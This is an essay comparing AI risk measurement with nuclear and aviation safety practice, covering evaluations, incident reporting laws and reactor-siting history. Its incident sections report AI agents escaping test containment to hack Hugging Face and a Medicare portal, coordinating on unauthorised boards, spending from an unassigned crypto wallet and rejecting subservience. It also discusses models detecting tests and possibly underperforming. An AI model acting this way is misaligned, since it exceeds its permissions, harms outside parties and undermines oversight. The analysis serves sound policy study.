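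Measurement can fail at the first step, elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform at its best through good instructions, useful tools, extra training and enough time. If the testers do this badly, a low score may reflect their methods more than the model's abilities. Outsiders may then find better methods months after release, and the figures from Davidson and colleagues suggest the gains could be large.

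Testing AI models at full strength can itself be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company ran internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of its models' abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

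Unlike the bacteria that food processors test for, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study did not show that models use this ability to mislead testers, but a model that can tell the difference could behave well only during tests, or perform badly on purpose. Raman and colleagues treat deceiving evaluators as a separate risk because it could undermine tests for every other hazard.

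Tests can become too easy as well. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Once a model beats the experts, developers can no longer use the test to show that the model falls safely short of expert knowledge. When later models get nearly everything right, the test cannot distinguish between them. The developer then has to build a harder test or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

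Assuming the worst is more cautious, but it can overstate the danger, because being able to answer questions about a virus is very different from being able to grow one.

### What happens when people use the model

Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model's help, test that later step directly. Anthropic ran one before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them.

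The participants in that trial only wrote plans, but Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models on tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, although that difference could also have been due to chance.

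The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could reduce a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than double them.

The two trials measured different things, so their results are compatible. A model can greatly improve a written plan without teaching anyone to keep cells alive. The laboratory trial is better evidence about real harm, but it was slow and expensive. Developers had released stronger models by the time its results came out, so its weak result is no reassurance about the models of December 2026. Novices also may not be the greatest concern, because a model might help someone with several years of training far more, and a trial of beginners would miss that.

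Raman and colleagues advise developers to distinguish a "minimal" from a "substantial" increase in risk by comparing against a suitable base case, and to leave a margin of safety. If a developer always compares its new model with the previous one, every increase may look small, even though five successive 1.4-fold increases would raise the risk more than fivefold. A fixed base case, such as what people could do with the internet and no AI, would show the accumulated increase.

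### Putting a number on the risk

Estimating harm takes more than a reliable uplift figure, because harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get materials and how well the safeguards work. A risk threshold would cover all of these factors by setting the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, as a nuclear benchmark does for core damage. A developer might promise to keep the yearly chance that its model contributes to a thousand deaths below one in 10,000.

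Raman and colleagues recount that at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold had been breached. The commitments let companies define those thresholds by capability, so they did not have to produce a probability. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would work out their own thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed defining the harms and acceptable risks as the first of ten gaps.

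Barrett, Murray and colleagues tried to calculate the missing numbers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and AI systems simulating experts estimated what a given score on a hacking test would mean for each of these factors. The researchers then ran simulations to combine the estimates.

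This kind of AI risk estimate has the same structure as a reactor analysis, which calculates a large risk by multiplying smaller quantities that are easier to think about. The inputs are much weaker, though, because pump failure rates come from records of pumps, while estimates of how a ten-point rise in a test score affects the number of successful attacks come mostly from opinion.

Multiplying uncertain estimates increases the uncertainty. Suppose three factors could each plausibly be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, and the errors are independent. Their product could then plausibly be about 50 times higher or lower. If the best guess is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the true figure could be anything from one in 200 years to one in 500,000. A regulator could not use that range to decide whether a model's risk is above or below a threshold of one in 1,000 years. Raman and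 colleagues similarly conclude that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give "a very broad plausible range" and no clear dividing line.

Such a model can still help a developer choose between safeguards. If a new filter halves the chance that each attack succeeds, it halves the expected damage however many attackers there are, provided they do not change their behaviour in response. The developer can make that comparison without knowing the total risk. Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise along these lines in 2024, in which developers would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds but would rely mostly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

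### How good are the industrial figures?

It would be unfair to hold AI to a standard of precision that industry has never met. By the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years. The best-known cases of severe core damage occurred in five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about one per 3,000 reactor-years, more than three times the American benchmark, and many plants' calculated rates were well below that benchmark.

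The comparison is crude. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type that Western regulators never licensed, and the three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same tsunami. Counting Fukushima as one event brings the rate down to about one in 5,000. But the shared cause points to a weakness in the method. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, they will fail together about once in 1,000, so overlooking that shared cause makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

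Analysts also disagree about the same plant. In ASSURANCE, a European project that began in the late 1990s, seven teams separately assessed the risks of one ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude, even though ammonia is about as well understood as any industrial hazard.

Regulators have long made decisions with figures that might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which weakens the argument that AI regulation has to wait for precise measurement. They could do so because safety did not depend on the figure alone. A reactor needs backup cooling and, in most countries, a strong containment building, whatever its calculated core damage frequency. When analysts disagree, they can often trace the difference to a particular assumption about a valve or the weather and look for more data.

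AI developers can copy the first of these practices by requiring several independent safeguards once a model comes anywhere near a threshold. The second is harder to copy because very little data could settle a disagreement between experts about how many terrorist groups would succeed with a model's help.

### The proposal for a common hazard scale

Even rough measurements would be more useful if every developer used the same ones. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Under current laws, two companies could get the same test results for similar models, apply different safeguards and both comply with their own frameworks.

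Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a federal scale of AI hazard levels on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for each level to have its own required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

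Kelly offers two models for the scale. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, using a sum of fractions much like the Seveso one. The biosafety levels published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rest instead on expert judgement about a germ and the work a laboratory does with it. The experts consider how easily the germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists.

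An AI scale would have to resemble the biosafety levels, since nobody has found a quantity in a model that corresponds to grams of plutonium. Anthropic already borrowed from those levels for the "AI Safety Levels" in its own policy. Kelly would have the government set the levels instead of each company. A company then could not relax its own threshold when a competitor got ahead, and a regulator could compare one developer's safeguards with another's. That would be a considerable improvement on the present arrangement even if the levels were fairly crude.

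A common scale would not correct flaws in the tests it relies on. Every developer could use the same test and get the same misleading result, for instance if all the models detected that they were being tested. A laboratory can usually rely on the same biosafety level for a germ for years because the germ's properties change slowly, but a model's abilities can change when somebody connects it to better tools. The agencies would therefore have to assign levels to a model together with its tools and intended use, and retest it when these changed. Six months is a short time to do this for loss of control, where even the developers disagree about what to measure. Checking the levels against real incidents is more practical for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because there have been many more cyberattacks.

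Keeping a scale secret would also defeat part of its purpose, because outsiders could not use it to check a company's claims. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Congress is considering more ambitious measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, although most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs used to develop them.

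A limit on the growth of capabilities would need an agreed unit of capability, which does not exist. A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and hours. But if training methods kept improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the government would have to halve the permitted compute every eight months just to keep capabilities level.

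## What does the record of AI incidents show so far?

Reactor analyses use failure rates from decades of plant records. AI has no comparable records, but incidents have begun to accumulate. Most of the recent ones involve agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into a software company and a government data portal, and OpenAI did not notice either breach at the time. Such cases show a good deal about how agents fail but provide almost no basis for calculating how often they do.

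### What aviation and nuclear power learn from their records

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because pilots and controllers understood the clearance differently. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

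Pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and circulates warnings, and it has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It treats the choice of a regulator or a non-regulator to run the system as a major design decision, and also looks at anonymity and near misses.

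American nuclear operators have less choice. They must send the regulator a written report within 60 days of discovering certain problems, such as a fault that could have disabled a safety system. The report covers the cause, the safety significance, any similar past events and the changes the operator will make. The regulator publishes these reports, and its analysts calculate how close the more serious events came to damaging the reactor core.

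They adopted that practice after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never heard about the Davis-Besse incident.

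Near-miss reports are good for finding causes, but they can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. An industry needs a reliable count of failures and a count of operations to measure that. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. Nuclear regulators similarly divide the number of failures by years of reactor operation.

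### The incidents of 2026

The best documented incident is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents directly attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while looking for ways past the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a talk by one of OpenAI's security engineers, reported that OpenAI's staff learned of the breakout only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the breach prompted a House bill that would let the government shut down risky models.

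The Medicare breach was a separate, earlier incident. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency Services Australia used for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

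*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay, and that agents might have compromised three other government systems.

By then, OpenAI had started voluntarily publishing reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by its models that their developers did not want. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports, which range from a model inventing data to one writing notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient. The total had reached 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the incidents dated from May or June and that OpenAI had often taken months to find them. In one, an agent paid for something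 from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning in its log that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Another of the 19 could be a second account of the Medicare breach. In June an agent got around the access controls of a government statistics website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website. The month and the type of site match the Medicare breach, but hospital bed data is an odd fit for a task about medical spending, so the published facts don't establish whether the two are the same. Adding the well-known breaches to the 19 would therefore risk counting a breach twice.

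| Event | When | What the agents did | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From mid-May | Used a public coding wiki as a message board | Outside researchers published the evidence |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Retrieved public and non-public data | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
| Hospital bed data | June | Bypassed access controls on an unnamed government site | OpenAI published a report in October |
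| Hugging Face | July | Broke into the company's systems | Hugging Face announced it |

Other developers have had incidents too. Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company, and Anthropic disclosed three cases of its models hacking outside firms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all four incidents happened because the same contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models internet access during testing.

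### Who has to report, and how quickly

All three American state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. The European duty is older and covers more kinds of harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
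| **Report goes to** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| **Reports made public** | First annual summary due from January 2027 | None yet due | Commission has confirmed receiving one, without publishing it |

The European code gives a provider two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI's confirmed report concerns the German wiki. The Commission would not say when the company sent it, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. It is also unclear which deadline applied, because a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit the security or harm category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises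 a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet its reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for mass casualties or enormous damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

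Under California's SB 53, a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents and have nothing to report if nobody is hurt, whereas a nuclear operator must report a safety system that could have failed. This is a serious gap in a law that the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describes as meant to produce evidence about AI risks. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further by making loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

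Shorter reporting deadlines would have a limited effect. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. A strict deadline could have shortened only the second period. It would also have sent the report to a regulator rather than to the people running the portal, who most needed to know.

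No disclosure duty covers such cases, so officials have had to request information themselves. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details of the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. Two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune.

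OpenAI's voluntary reports are the nearest thing AI has to a public near-miss system. The company has also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In aviation, however, such reports go outside the company. An AI equivalent could let engineers at any developer report confidentially to a body that cannot fine them but could warn other developers. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but those reports must meet the same high threshold.

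### What the published cases leave out

OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki incident, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A safety record should include similar incidents, even if a research paper can reasonably leave them out, because repetition can show investigators that a problem is common or that a repair has failed. Outside researchers later found signs of the agents on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, Fortune (2026) reported.

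Published totals depend heavily on who looked for incidents and what they chose to release. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from recent Anthropic documents describing its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's, because a company that published nothing would not appear in them at all. METR adds that many public descriptions contain too little information to interpret easily.

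Incidents are also hard to count because they have no natural unit. The Hugging Face breach could be one event, six days of events or 700 events, one for each agent. The OECD's public incident monitor covers the breach in two entries, dated three days apart, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the opposite problem in Scientific American, that people have lumped together incidents with different causes.

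Larger collections have the same problem. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. The rate rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, which suggests that publicity doesn't explain all of the increase, though the number of agents in use was probably growing too. People are also more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones, so dividing 698 by 180,000 gives a rate only for posted transcripts, which is of little use to anyone writing a safety plan.

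AI has one advantage over early aviation, which is that agents run on computers that can log every action. A developer can therefore count operations exactly and search old records for failures it missed. OpenAI's review of billions of runs shows that this is possible at scale. If the company published the number of runs it searched, by model and type of task, along with every failure it found, outsiders could begin to calculate failure rates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators.

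At present the developer decides who sees such material. After the July breach, OpenAI (2026) invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. American air accident investigators, by contrast, can investigate without being invited.

### What 3,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose a developer had a proper count and it showed no failures at all. Statisticians have a simple rule for this case. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

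(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A system that fails once in a million runs would fail about a thousand times in a billion runs.

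The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that the trials are independent, and that somebody would notice a failure. AI tests often break these conditions. If the 3,000 trials were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the model nearly always handles a given task the same way, the developer has closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about one in ten.

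Pooling different models causes a similar error. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials without a failure on each of three successive models and reports an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. Only the last 1,000 trials involve the model it is about to release, so the bound for that model is about one in 333. If the two older models never fail and the new one fails once in 400 attempts, there is still about an 8% chance of seeing no failures in all 3,000 trials. The developer can use the older models' trials to justify a lower bound only if it has separate reason to think the new model behaves like them.

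Even trials of the same model may not be comparable. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A failure rate from stripped-down internal tests would therefore greatly overstate the danger in ChatGPT. A clean record in ChatGPT would be little evidence that internal use, where the breaches happened, is safe.

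People who adapt cause a worse problem because, unlike the bad weather an aircraft faces, they can search for weak points. If each new phrasing of a dangerous request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through a filter, someone who tries 1,000 independent versions has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. They can then reuse it and post it online, after which the failure rate for that request could approach 100% until the developer fixes the filter. The 3,000 clean trials covered only the attacks that the testers thought of at the time.

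### Do small incidents warn of large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt no one. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones. BP's Texas City refinery is the standard counterexample. Managers there took a low and improving injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe, before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The rate reflected injuries such as falls and cut hands, but did not measure the risk of overfilling a distillation tower, which led to the explosion.

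Texas City had a different kind of warning. The stack that released the fatal vapour had released flammable vapour at least eight times in the previous decade. Small incidents can warn of a disaster if they involve the same hazard and the same failing controls, but a general count of minor accidents does not separate those incidents from the rest.

By that standard, the Hugging Face breach had real precursors. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security engineer also says the breakout was the second. The incidents plausibly share a cause. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, argues that automated graders had probably rewarded undetected cheating in earlier training,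 which made further cheating more likely. In the hospital bed case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had got the data. OpenAI has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which could prevent large breaches as well as small ones.

The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A skilled group planning an attack has good reason to hide its failures, and it may need to succeed only once. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm would also cause few minor incidents beforehand. Developers can study one kind of near miss, the dangerous requests that their filters block. Logs of these requests show what attackers have tried, but they omit the most worrying attempts, which are those the filters did not recognise.

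## How did regulators judge reactors and aircraft before accidents had taught them?

American officials began requiring safety analyses for reactors in the late 1940s, when there were few reactors and almost no accidents to study. That makes nuclear power the best test of whether safety plans can work without a long accident record. If they could not, AI's short record would be a strong argument against them. Aviation officials had plenty of crashes to learn from, but those did not prepare them for the first jet airliner.

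### Trials on paper

In June 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned all the country's reactors, created the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel of experts under the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes Teller's conclusion that the committee could not rely on trial and error and "the trials had to be on paper". He reasoned that a mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people and one in planning an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a release from a badly placed reactor could endanger an entire city.

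The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they succeeded, they treated the designers' analysis as inadequate. The committee's first engineer objected that safeguards should come from experience, not theory. AI safety plans now face much the same objection. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties, and the committee, which had no other method, continued to judge reactors by imagined accidents.

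By 1951 the AEC required a "hazards summary report" on each planned reactor, usually before it decided whether to allow construction at the site. The designers had to list every known hazard, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions they had used to evaluate it. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material would escape if the safeguards failed, and describe who lived and worked within range.

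For example, the *Hazards Summary Report for the Battelle Research Reactor*, by Chastain, Redmond and colleagues, analysed a small reactor in Ohio. It covered a "maximum credible" and a "maximum hypothetical" accident, including the radiation from a drifting cloud and from material that rain would wash out of it. It also has a section headed "Catastrophe plan".

Engineers wrote these safety plans themselves, without an accident record to draw on. Teller's procedure needs only a second group of experts whose job is to think of a worse accident than the first group did. AI laws could require this review today, but none of the American state laws gives outside experts that job.

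### Seventeen miles of empty land

The committee's main safeguard was distance. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the radius of the area around a reactor that the owner had to control and keep empty (histories often date the rule to the committee's 1950 report). With R in miles and P as the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, the rule was:

R = 0.01 × √P

A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat has a P of 10,000. The square root is 100, so the radius is one mile. A modern power station producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, or about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, has a P of 3 million and a radius of just over 17 miles. The owner would have to keep about 940 square miles empty, roughly three times the land area of New York City.

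The committee assumed that half the fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, would escape in a cloud and that no building would hold them back. This assumption was very cautious, but the committee also accepted that a person at the boundary might receive 300 roentgens of radiation, enough to cause severe illness and kill some people. People could live in a "hazard area" beyond the boundary, provided that it contained no large town or important industry. The committee could not find a formula for the size of that area because it depended too much on local weather, water and ground.

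The rule suited government reactors in the desert, but electricity companies wanted to build near their customers to save on transmission costs. General Electric enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell as a substitute for distance, and nearly all later American power reactors had a containment building of some kind. By 1956 the AEC expected containment to replace or supplement isolation.

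### The accident that regulators chose to plan for

Even with containment, the AEC still had to decide how bad an accident to assume. It would have had to put reactors hundreds of miles from the nearest town if it assumed the worst conceivable accident, but it could have approved a reactor anywhere if it assumed that every safeguard would work.

Reactor regulators settled on the "maximum credible accident", which they defined as the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause. For ordinary water-cooled reactors, this was a complete break in a large cooling pipe, after which the water escaped and the fuel melted. They assumed the containment building would survive and leak only 0.1% a day.

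Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's work on siting, used this accident to calculate a set of required distances. A person standing at the edge of the owner's land for the first two hours could receive no more than 25 rems to the whole body or 300 rems to the thyroid. For this kind of radiation a rem equals a roentgen, so Beck's whole-body limit was a twelfth of the dose that Teller's committee had accepted. Despite the stricter limit, the required distances shrank enormously. The table compares the old formula's results for three early power reactors with the figures Mazuzan and Walker give for the criteria the AEC adopted in 1962.

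| Reactor | Heat output | Radius under the old rule | Radius under the 1962 criteria | Actual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Illinois | 630 MW | 7.9 miles | 0.5 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Indian Point, New York | 585 MW | 7.6 miles | 0.48 miles | 0.3 miles |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 MW | 2.4 miles | 0.22 miles | 0.23 miles |

Dresden's owner needed about 1/250 of the land that the old rule would have required. The smaller area was safe only if the containment building held. Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, did not meet even the new distance, but the AEC accepted its double containment as compensation.

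Some of the numbers were little better than guesses. Mazuzan and Walker call the thyroid limit "completely arbitrary", and a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that it should be half as high. Before the limit existed, the AEC's advisers approved the Elk River reactor even though its designers estimated a thyroid dose of 4,800 rems in the maximum credible accident. The advisers worried about setting such a lenient precedent, but relied on the containment and on extra land around the plant.

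Industry representatives complained in 1959 that fixed figures would soon be out of date, and the AEC withdrew its first proposal. Its safety advisers later warned that precise numbers would give the public a false impression of certainty. Beck replied that published figures, even arbitrary ones, were better than undefined judgement. He expected companies to do more research if they had an official number to beat. The AEC published the criteria as an interim guide and invited applicants to argue for exceptions.

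Beck's argument also supports a common hazard scale for AI, like the one Senator Kelly has proposed. A crude public threshold gives a developer a reason to produce evidence that its model deserves a lower rating. But the regulator has to be able to reject weak evidence, or the developer will find it easier to argue the rating down than to make the model safer.

### Two attempts to calculate the odds

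Regulators used the maximum credible accident to decide what a reactor had to withstand, but it didn't show how likely a worse accident was. In 1956, while Congress was debating a liability law for reactor accidents, the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to study a hypothetical reactor disaster. Two AEC officials warned that on many points the researchers could do little more than "make intelligent guesses".

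Brookhaven's study, WASH-740, appeared in March 1957. It considered a fairly small power reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case, half the fission products escaped into the air. The study estimated that this would cause between zero and 3,400 deaths, depending on the weather and particle size, along with up to 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

The researchers had much more trouble estimating the probability of a major release. Reactors had not run for long enough to supply a failure rate, and the researchers knew too little about the individual parts to calculate one. Some of the experts they consulted refused to give a number because people might mistake it for knowledge. Those who answered put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable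 basis in fact".

They nevertheless worked out what the most pessimistic estimate would mean for 100 reactors if each accident killed 3,000 people:

100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year on average

That was a yearly risk of about one in 50 million for each person in the US at the time, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The most optimistic estimate implied three deaths every 10,000 years. The AEC could not use a range that wide to decide whether to license a particular plant. It could still make decisions because its siting method required engineers to work out what would happen in one specified accident, which they could do without knowing how often it would occur.

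A better calculation came in 1975 with WASH-1400, a large study for the Atomic Energy Commission led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It traced possible disasters back to combinations of smaller failures. A task force from the commission's regulatory staff reviewed the draft (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). The final version put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and concluded that nuclear power was far less risky than fires, dam failures or air crashes.

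Critics inside and outside the government replied that the study had missed many routes to a major accident and that its summary claimed more than the data supported. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

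### What the paper trials missed

By then regulators knew that one of their main assumptions was wrong. In the 1960s electricity companies ordered reactors far larger than any in use, a practice engineers called "design by extrapolation". Operators had experience only with reactors of up to about 200 megawatts of electricity. The AEC issued construction permits for 28 reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts before the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant had started up.

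A larger core produces more heat after it shuts down, but manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings to match. In 1967 an AEC task force found that a melted core could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. The 1962 criteria had allowed short distances on the assumption that the containment would hold.

Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. In 1970 and 1971 researchers in Idaho drained the water from a heated model core nine inches long and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting how emergency cooling would behave were unreliable. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and differed from the model in other ways. In response,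 the AEC set interim standards that forced some plants to run at lower power, but it also tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

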